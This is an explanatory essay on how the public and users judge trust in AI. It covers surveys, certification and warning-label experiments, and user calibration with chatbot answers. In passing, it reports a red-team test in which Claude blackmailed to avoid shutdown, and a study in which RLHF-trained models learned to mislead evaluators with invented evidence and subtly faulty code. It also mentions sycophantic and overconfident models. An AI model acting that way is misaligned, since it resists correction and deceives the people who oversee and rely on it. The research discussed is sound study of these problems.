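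People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and most of their colleagues stay. Those colleagues' silence is reassuring only if they saw the same evidence and were free to object. But they have salaries and equity to protect, and until 2024, OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements could make speaking out very expensive even for people who had left. Outsiders can therefore infer little from silence, which is perhaps the most lasting damage the agreements did.

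A second insiders' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026, and this time the companies endorsed it. An employee risks less by signing a letter her employer supports, so her signature is weaker evidence of how strongly she feels. The companies' endorsement is informative because they profit from speed and have little commercial reason to call it a problem. However, a company can endorse a collective slowdown without giving anything up, since it can keep going at full speed until its competitors agree to slow down too.

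### Why bad news counts for more

Paul Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create. His evidence came from a survey about the managers of a fictitious nuclear power plant. The archived data record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), describes the survey's design. Participants read 45 hypothetical news events and said whether each would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and by how much. They rated each event as if it were the only one.

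The participants were 103 college students. Bad news, such as an accident or a cover-up, had far more effect on them than good news, such as a year without safety problems. The only good news that had a strong effect was that local citizens and environmentalists would sit on an advisory board with legal power to shut the plant down, which would give outsiders authority as well as information.

Slovic suggested several causes for the asymmetry. Accidents are specific and visible, while safe operation is mostly an absence of events. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. And distrust tends to perpetuate itself, because people avoid those they distrust and so miss experiences that might change their minds.

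This pattern can be rational. Suppose a careful plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 10% chance. A year without a serious accident is almost equally likely at both (99% against 90%), so it should make an observer only slightly more confident that the plant is careful. An accident is ten times as likely at the careless plant, so it should make her much more confident that the plant is careless. Months of ordinary chatbot use, like a year without an accident, are only weak evidence that the model is safe.

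Slovic's students were responding to imaginary news about an industry that many people already disliked, so the effect may have had as much to do with their existing attitudes as with the news. Later research supports part of this objection. Two surveys on the nuclear power and food supply industries found that people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after either good or bad news. For *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon asked people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with firm views for or against it tended to interpret events in line with those views. Bad news had more effect than good news on people with intermediate views.

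If AI is similar, the asymmetry should be strongest among people who haven't made up their minds. In Anthropic's case, that includes most Americans. Good news will do little to win over a company's committed opponents, and its admirers may keep trusting it after bad news.

### Confidence in institutions

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed people in 47 countries and used a statistical model to identify what predicts trust in AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reports the model's main coefficients, which measure how strongly each factor is associated with trust when the others are held constant. Confidence in institutions had the largest coefficient, at 0.62, followed by the perceived benefits of AI at 0.23 and knowledge of AI at 0.11. Concern about AI's risks had a coefficient of −0.08.

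These figures don't establish that better institutions would make people trust AI more. Respondents answered all the questions in one survey, and the relationship could run the other way. Someone who gets on well with a chatbot may conclude that the company behind it is competent and that the rules must be adequate. The questions also overlap, because the model's measure of institutional confidence includes confidence in the organisations that develop AI, and a person who trusts AI systems almost certainly has some confidence in the organisations that make them.

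A third factor could also produce both attitudes. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 country samples and found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of thinking AI good for humanity. People with this optimism might well trust both AI and the institutions around it, without either attitude causing the other.

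In the model, confidence in "institutions" means confidence in the governance of AI, not in government generally, and comparing Denmark with Romania shows why the distinction matters. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes tended to trust their national parliament, compared with 25% of Romanians. Yet in the KPMG survey, Romanians trusted AI slightly more than Danes did (4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale). They also rated the safeguards around AI as more adequate (4.2 against 3.7), which fits the model.

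The comparison covers only two countries, and more of the Romanian sample had degrees (56% against 45%), so we can't conclude much from it. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people simply extend their trust in the state to AI. Flanders and Nungsari discuss the possibility that some people instead welcome AI because they distrust the humans it might replace.

### Experiments on company conduct

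To find out what changes people's minds, researchers have to vary what people are told and measure the effect, but few studies do this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments.

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, recruited 600 people in Singapore in February 2024 and showed them short descriptions of imaginary AI companies. Each description combined statements about five aspects of the company, with three possible levels for each aspect. Participants rated 40 companies, and the researchers treated the first 13 ratings as practice and analysed the other 27. The table shows how many points each statement added to a company's rating, compared with the lowest level for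 that aspect.

| Aspect | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanation of how its AI works | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Does not envision benefits for society, ignores customers' feedback | Envisions benefits, ignores feedback: +0.69 | Envisions benefits, uses feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | Follows its own internal standards | National industry standards: +0.47 | International industry standards: +0.62 |
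| Data | A little public data | A lot of public data: +0.43 | A little data designed for the task: +0.02 (not significant) |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also works in certain complex ones: +0.12 | Also works in a variety of complex ones: +0.14 |

The model predicts a trust score of about 2.9 points for a company at the lowest level on every aspect, and full explanations alone would raise it to about 4.7. Outside standards also raised trust, but only about a third as much. Technical performance hardly mattered. Prissé and colleagues think this is because people assumed the technology would work well enough for their ordinary needs.

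Reading that the company provided explanations was enough to improve participants' rating of it, though they never read the explanations themselves. The experiment therefore measured whether trust increased but not whether the company deserved it, and an untrustworthy company could benefit from making the same claim if nobody checked it. Singapore is also a special case because its people are unusually confident in their government's ability to regulate AI. The participants came from Telegram groups for experiment volunteers and probably included a high proportion of students.

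### Experiments on certification

Independent certification should be harder to fake than a company's description of itself. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that such certification could earn "well-founded trust" by giving buyers, regulators and investors a signal they can act on. The paper is a proposal, however, and experiments on certification labels have had mixed results.

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) combined 12 interviews with a representative survey of 302 people in Switzerland. Labels raised survey respondents' trust in AI and willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about how well the model performed were harder to address.

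*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) also found, in three experiments, that labels raised trust and the intention to use AI. The first experiment recruited 128 people, mostly living in Germany, through social media and direct messages. That sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In later experiments, labels worked better when they listed the principles behind them, and seeing a certified system made people trust uncertified ones less. This could hurt careful small developers that can't afford certification.

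*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that certification seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood this kind least. If people don't know the certifier, a seal just adds another organisation they have to trust.

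A label's effect may also depend on how trustworthy the system already is. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes earlier work on a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness above which labels no longer raise trust in a system. This might explain some of the null results. It would also mean that carelessly issued labels raise trust mainly in systems that deserve less of it.

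Most of these experiments could not show whether labels helped people trust the right systems. When researchers decide at random who sees a label, the label carries no information about the system's quality, so any extra trust is a response to the label alone. To test whether certification helps, an experiment has to include both good and bad systems and record when people follow each system's advice.

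One recent experiment did vary the system's quality. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the research by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an online study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, those who saw a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they used it, certification no longer directly affected trust, and the system's reliability became the strongest influence. Poor performance fell further short of people's expectations when the system was certified, and this reduced their trust.

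In the same study, certification improved well-placed trust in one way: when the system was unreliable, it helped people follow correct advice more often. But well-placed trust also requires people to reject incorrect advice, and lower vigilance could make that less likely. Participants could also learn from experience how reliable the system was, which they could not do with a safety claim about biological weapons.

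### Warnings and disclosure

Telling people about a fault can lower their trust without changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people saw either no label or one of three increasingly severe labels on a sycophantic AI system, meaning one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. The mildest label, which said only that the system was AI, made no detectable difference.

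The two stronger labels lowered moral trust in the system by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small, and several fell below 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The labels also did little to make people less susceptible to the system's advice, although better-placed trust ought to change how people act on advice.

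Honesty can also reduce trust. Lucau and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI. Those experiments were not about AI developers, but they suggest why a company might hesitate to publish an unflattering test result. In Singapore, people rewarded companies for offering explanations in general, but they might react differently to an explanation that contained bad news.

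### Alarming claims by the industry

Some people in AI blame the industry's own warnings for public distrust. In his letter *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Andrew Ng argues that hype about AI's dangers, such as comparisons with nuclear weapons, has done real damage, and that much of it came from leading AI companies that wanted their technology to seem extraordinarily powerful. He also suspects that some people exaggerate the risks to win laws that would hold back competing products, such as open-source models.

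Ng's main example is a test in which Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with being shut down. The researchers had worked hard to leave the model few other options, but he says news reports led many people to believe that the behaviour had occurred naturally. His complaint is fair, because a red team's results don't measure how often a model does the same thing in ordinary use.

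Years of warnings about catastrophe have probably affected public opinion, but Ng offers no evidence of how much. His letter also mentions reasons for distrust that don't depend on such warnings, including job losses, deepfakes and harmful advice to children. Warning of risks might even make a company seem more honest, since it appears to have a commercial interest in playing them down. An experiment could test this by showing randomly chosen people a chief executive's warning and measuring their trust in the technology and the company separately.

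The accuracy of the warnings determines whether the lost trust was well placed. If the warnings are exaggerated, Ng is right that companies should stop making them. But if they are roughly correct, the public has learned something important, and a company that kept quiet to protect its reputation would deserve less trust.

### Lack of knowledge

The evidence is mixed for another common explanation, that people distrust AI because they don't understand it and education would make them more favourable. Sociologists call this the deficit model. Participants in Singapore who were better at recognising the characteristics of AI gave companies slightly higher ratings. But the coefficient for knowledge in the KPMG model is small, and Lucau and colleagues describe a Danish project in which people who understood AI better took a more critical approach to it. Slovic also rejected the idea that conflicts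 over risk result from public ignorance or irrationality.

The best-known reply to the deficit model comes from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north-west of England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the Cumbrian hills. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep in June, and officials said the restrictions would last about three weeks. They assumed the soil would soon bind the caesium, as clay soils do. But in the acid, peaty soils of the uplands, plants kept absorbing the caesium, and the sheep kept eating the plants. The last restrictions in Cumbria ended only in 2012.

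Wynne interviewed the farmers and described their experience in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). The scientists knew far more about radiation, but official advice often ignored the farmers' greater knowledge of hill farming. For example, scientists testing a mineral that might absorb the caesium kept sheep in fenced plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep would not thrive in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

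The farmers also lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, then called Windscale, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Some suspected that part of the contamination was older than Chernobyl. Officials insisted that the caesium's chemical signature ruled this out, but they later accepted that about half of it came from earlier sources, including the fire and weapons tests. The farmers had seen experts make confident predictions that failed, dismiss local knowledge and admit uncertainty only when they had to, so lessons in radiation physics would not have restored their trust.

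Wynne's study shows that distrust can be a reasonable judgment of how an institution behaves, even among people who can't check its science, but not how often such judgments are right. The farmers could test part of the advice against decades of work on the same land, whereas most people have no comparable experience for checking a developer's claims about a frontier model. Judging a company by its conduct can also lead people to trust it too much, because it may be open and polite and still make serious technical mistakes. But when a developer confidently announces that a model is safe and then has to correct itself, the public can have some reason to doubt its next announcement, even without understanding the model.

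## Whether users can tell when an AI tool is wrong

People get direct evidence about a chatbot by using it, and the Reddit posts that Pessianzadeh and colleagues analysed suggest that many people base their trust on this experience. The quality of that evidence depends on whether users notice wrong answers. In experiments people have often failed to notice them, especially when they knew little about the subject and had no quick way to check.

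### From an answer to a decision

A parent who asks GOV.UK Chat about childcare judges how likely the answer is to be right, then accepts, checks or ignores it. She doesn't already know the rules, so she has to rely on cues such as how long the answer is, how fluent and confident it sounds, and whether the chatbot has been right before.

Fluent writing is much weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. Someone who doesn't know the childcare rules would usually struggle to write three clear paragraphs about them, but a language model writes fluently whether or not it is right.

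How sure a user needs to be of an AI tool's answer before skipping a check depends on the effort of checking and the harm a mistake would do. Suppose that reading the linked guidance takes five minutes and always exposes an error, while acting on a wrong answer would waste 100 minutes. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 5%. If the real chance is 10% but she thinks it is 2%, she will skip a check she ought to make and may follow wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance. Rejecting advice that is right is called under-reliance.

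### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is in answers and how often those answers are right. A user who is 80% sure of each of 50 answers is well calibrated if 40 of them are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

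ECE = Σ (n_g ÷ N) × |confidence_g − accuracy_g|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_g is the number in group g, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, not its direction. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration.

For example, suppose a user is 90% sure of each of 60 answers, 42 of which are right, and 70% sure of each of another 40, 20 of which are right. Accuracy is 70% in the first group and 50% in the second, so she is overconfident by 0.2 in both. Her ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.20.

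Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The user in the example gave her higher rating to 42 of the 62 right answers and 18 of the 38 wrong ones. If ties count as half, her AUC is about 0.60, not much better than guessing.

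A person can have either skill, calibration or discrimination, without the other. If the same user had been 62% sure of every answer, she would have been perfectly calibrated, but her confidence would not have helped her find the 38 wrong answers. If she had been 95% sure of every right answer and 90% sure of every wrong one, she would have discriminated perfectly but been poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.37. Good calibration may be enough for deciding whether to use a tool at all, but deciding which of its answers to check requires discrimination.

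### How people judge a model's explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both skills using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and Google's PaLM 2, all available by mid-2024. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and these probabilities can serve as a measure of its confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities.

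In the first experiment, 122 US residents each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered ten subjects and ranged from high-school to professional level, so most participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

The table gives the results, along with those for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, which came from a second experiment.

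| Model and questions | ECE: model | ECE: people, ordinary explanations | ECE: people, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: people, ordinary explanations | AUC: people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

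With the model's ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's own probabilities distinguished them much better, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people's poor calibration was mostly overconfidence.

The calibration errors probably exaggerate how badly people judge everyday answers. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who correctly expected the model's usual accuracy of about 85% would have looked overconfident. This matters less for the discrimination results, because AUC depends on how people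 rank the answers, not on their overall confidence.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began by saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Each kind came in a long version, a short version and a version with no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one 34. The 179 participants trusted answers more when the wording was surer, as we would hope. They also trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC on that task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

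The wording in that experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as when "I am not sure" came with an answer the model gave a low probability. Both calibration and discrimination improved for all three models. On the trivia questions, people were slightly better calibrated than the model.

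This is a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently followed its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give the best results on the same data, which biases the results in the method's favour. But when they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, ECE was still 0.20 and AUC 0.65, both better than with ordinary explanations.

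Judging the model's answers more accurately did not help participants answer more accurately themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which agreed with the model's 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time. When participants overruled a model, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. Matched wording did not improve their answers, because participants who realised that an answer was doubtful usually had nothing better to replace it with. In ordinary life they could look it up, so the experiment may understate how useful it is to know when to doubt a model.

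There was no clear evidence that participants who thought they knew a subject well judged the model's answers on it any better. However, they may not have known the subject as well as they thought, and the experiment included few real experts.

### Training on human approval

Explanations may sound more confident than they should, partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer long, confident answers, or approve wrong answers that look right, the training will reward those answers too.

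*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the reading task, 35 evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They were shown the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

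| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | All outputs that evaluators misjudged, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points in all three cases, but barely improved the outputs' accuracy. In the first case, evaluators did worse than chance at judging whether answers were correct.

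The evaluators' comments and the models' outputs suggest that errors became harder to spot after RLHF. In the reading task, the models had already invented evidence and picked convenient quotations before RLHF, but afterwards they did so more convincingly and with fewer contradictions. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running a few tests, which faulty programs often passed. One faulty program written after RLHF passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the program from before RLHF passed 58%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

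Wen and colleagues used small models from 2023, and developers have since changed their training methods substantially, so the percentages don't apply to current chatbots. Three minutes is also too little time to read a passage of several thousand words. In the programming task, programs earned their reward by passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for approval. But the mechanism is plausible for any model whose training rewards approval, and many users spend less than three minutes on an answer. Models that the researchers trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

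Models' own confidence is still unreliable in 2026. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that models in a 2026 study stated an average confidence of 88% but got 79% of answers right, and that their overconfidence grew as questions became harder. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, which made them less well calibrated. Asking for the probability that an answer is true, as Steyvers and colleagues did for trivia, reduced this bias the most, but expected calibration error was still 9.8 percentage points higher for the model's own answers.

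These results are about the models, not the people who use them. Nobody seems to have clearly replicated Steyvers and colleagues' main experiment with 2026 models, and the older calibration figures may no longer hold. Someone who is 90% sure of every answer has an ECE of 0.40 with a model that is right half the time and zero with one that is right 90% of the time, even though she can't tell which answers are wrong in either case. As errors become rarer, accepting every answer becomes a better policy on average, but people get less practice at spotting the errors that remain.

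### Knowledge, checking and feedback

People are probably best at judging AI answers when they know the subject, can check the answers easily and soon find out if they were wrong. The childminder who deals with the same form every term has all three advantages. A programmer can often run code within seconds, but Wen and colleagues' study of students shows that passing a few quick tests is weaker evidence of correct code than it seems.

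Medical answers are much harder for most users to check. According to a poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. *CARE-Bench* also cites a test of ChatGPT Health on written case descriptions, in which the tool recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could safely manage at home. A patient with no medical training would have to notice such errors herself, and if she stays at home with a serious illness, she may notice too late.

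Patients do not necessarily become more sceptical when the stakes are high. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which patients often trusted medical recommendations from AI more than those from clinicians, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong. It also mentions a ChatGPT user who needed hospital treatment for bromide poisoning after following advice on cutting down on salt.

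In a University of Oxford trial, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used any source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 45%, no better than the group that chose its own sources.

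Some participants left out details that the chatbot needed, a problem that arose before there was any answer to judge. Others received a good suggestion among several poor ones and didn't choose it, so they failed to tell good advice from bad. Newer models may ask better questions, which could help with missing details. Still, the trial shows that a model's score on a medical test can greatly overstate how well people will do with its help.

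Even experts can misjudge a tool if they get the wrong kind of feedback. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 software developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers completed 246 real tasks on projects where they had worked for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

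Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. The developers knew their projects well and could see whether the code worked, but they couldn't judge their speed without knowing how long the same task would have taken without AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning made even less accurate predictions, expecting savings of 39% and 38%.

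The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In an update on a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect and a small slowdown. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because developers who expected the most from AI were often unwilling to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made them choosier as well.

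Developers' beliefs about their own speed may still be too optimistic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR did not time their work, so the size of any error is unknown. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work. Seven respondents put that increase at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

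### Confidence scores and practice

Explanations leave out useful information about a model's confidence, so one possible remedy is to show users that confidence as a number. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), before chatbots were common. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model that was right 84% of the time. Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar cases.

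The scores helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing when to doubt a model helps only if the person knows something the model doesn't. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' results. In a separate experiment, explaining each prediction had no noticeable effect on whether people trusted the right ones.

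Zhang and colleagues' model had accurate confidence scores, but many AI tools don't. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

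Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. People with the overconfident AI followed more wrong advice, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence was accurate, 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 points when it was underconfident. The nine-point overconfidence of language models in 2026 is close to the ten-point error that about three-quarters of people with the overconfident AI missed.

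Li and colleagues then gave another 126 people practice with immediate feedback and told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. This time, about three-quarters recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice less often, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected its right advice more often, so overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Many seem to have concluded that an AI with misleading confidence scores was also bad at recognising cities, rather than mentally lowering each score by ten points and continuing to use it.

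Correcting the scores may not be enough either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) gave people forecasts of rain and loan repayment. Calibrating the forecasts did not by itself make people's decisions follow them more closely. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so the researchers exaggerated the calibrated numbers to compensate. They might, for example, show an 80% chance as 90%. People's decisions then followed the forecasts more closely, although people didn't report more trust.

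Following a forecast more closely helps only if the forecast is good. Exaggerating the numbers also means telling users something false to make them act as if they had understood the truth, and they might reasonably feel deceived if they found out.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment on teaching people to judge their own certainty. In it, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. They first made 100 judgements with immediate feedback, then practised while seeing predictions from a 94% accurate AI, and finally worked alone. During practice with the AI, one group saw probabilities that were too cautious for such an accurate model, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's classifications.

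Only the first group became better calibrated. The novices were right about 70% of the time, but almost half their initial judgements were at least 90% certain in one direction or the other. A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time also gives most of its answers with very high confidence, so it probably gave them little reason to be less certain. The cautious AI did give the first group a reason, although it didn't make them any more accurate than the others. The experiment tested how people judged cells, not how they judged an AI's answers, so it doesn't show that similar practice would help people using chatbots.

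GOV.UK Chat gives the same warning with every answer, so the warning may make users less confident overall but can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The labels on sycophantic AI likewise did little to change how people responded to advice. GOV.UK Chat's links are more promising because they make answers easier to check, and users who check don't have to guess from the wording whether an answer is right. The links still only help users who doubt an answer enough to click.

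### Good experience and rare failures

Users also rely on past experience, which is reasonable when failures are common. If a chatbot gets one answer in five wrong, a user who can recognise errors will find out within a day or two. But as with the careful and careless power plants, a clean record is weak evidence about failures that are rare but serious, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated.

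Suppose that a tool has the same probability p of failing each time someone uses it. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, we can rule out any value of p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest value we can't rule out is therefore the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

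| Uses without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

An AI tool that has been used 300 times without a failure could still fail once in every 100 uses. The real failure rate may be far lower, but the user's own record is too short to establish that. To show by experience alone that the tool fails less than once in 100,000 uses, someone would need about 300,000 uses without a failure, which would take 41 years at 20 questions a day.

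This bound assumes, among other things, that the user notices every failure. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading tests, evaluators caught only about 30% of the wrong answers from a model trained with RLHF. If she noticed failures at that rate, 300 apparently clean uses would be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3.3%. For credence goods such as a model's safety, she might notice no failures at all, in which case the record would place no limit on the failure rate.

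The uses also have to be independent. Three hundred questions about the same childcare form are closer to one test than to 300, because a model that gets the form right once will probably keep getting it right. Past uses must also resemble future ones, since a clean record on childcare is little evidence that the model will be right about immigration rules.

Finally, the tool has to stay the same. When a developer releases a new version of a model, it may fail more or less often, and on different questions. Strictly speaking, the user has to start counting again. The old record still has some value if the versions are similar, but a user can't usually tell how similar they are, or even that the model has changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that an update can lead people to accept or reject the wrong recommendations even when it makes the model more accurate overall. A parent who has learned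 to trust the chatbot on childcare and double-check it on tax could find that the new version makes most of its mistakes on childcare.

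## How laypeople can judge experts and safety reports they cannot check

Someone who can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is right can ask a person who knows the subject. Almost everyone has to ask an expert about a credence good such as a model's safety. But judging an expert seems to require the knowledge that the layperson lacks.

### Believing without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needed its carburettor rebuilt. He argued that such beliefs can be rational. If a layperson has good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe something, the layperson has good reason to believe it too, even if he could never follow the expert's evidence. A layperson who insisted on checking everything himself would have cruder and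 less reliable beliefs.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors from different specialities. They examined about 2.5 million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. The teams behind a system card likewise rely on each other's results.

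Hardwig held that a layperson has no evidence for an expert's claim, only evidence that the expert knows what he is talking about. Ben Almassi disputes this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, but on either view the layperson's belief is only as good as her reasons for trusting the expert. Hardwig thought those reasons were often weak. He thought the right questions might expose only a few of the more obvious quacks. When even the best experts disagree, he thought a layperson should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on some non-rational basis.

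### The king and the dairy farmer

A government or a rich investor can hire experts but still has to choose them. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that money can't buy expertise when the buyer can't distinguish real experts from others who claim to be experts.

His example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in May 1774. That same year Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, scratched the arms of his wife and two children and rubbed in pus from a cow with cowpox, because dairy farmers knew that cowpox protected people against smallpox. His family stayed healthy through several outbreaks. The king could have offered a fortune for this method, but Jesty would have had to compete with many faith healers and snake oil sellers, and the royal doctors would probably have warned against him.

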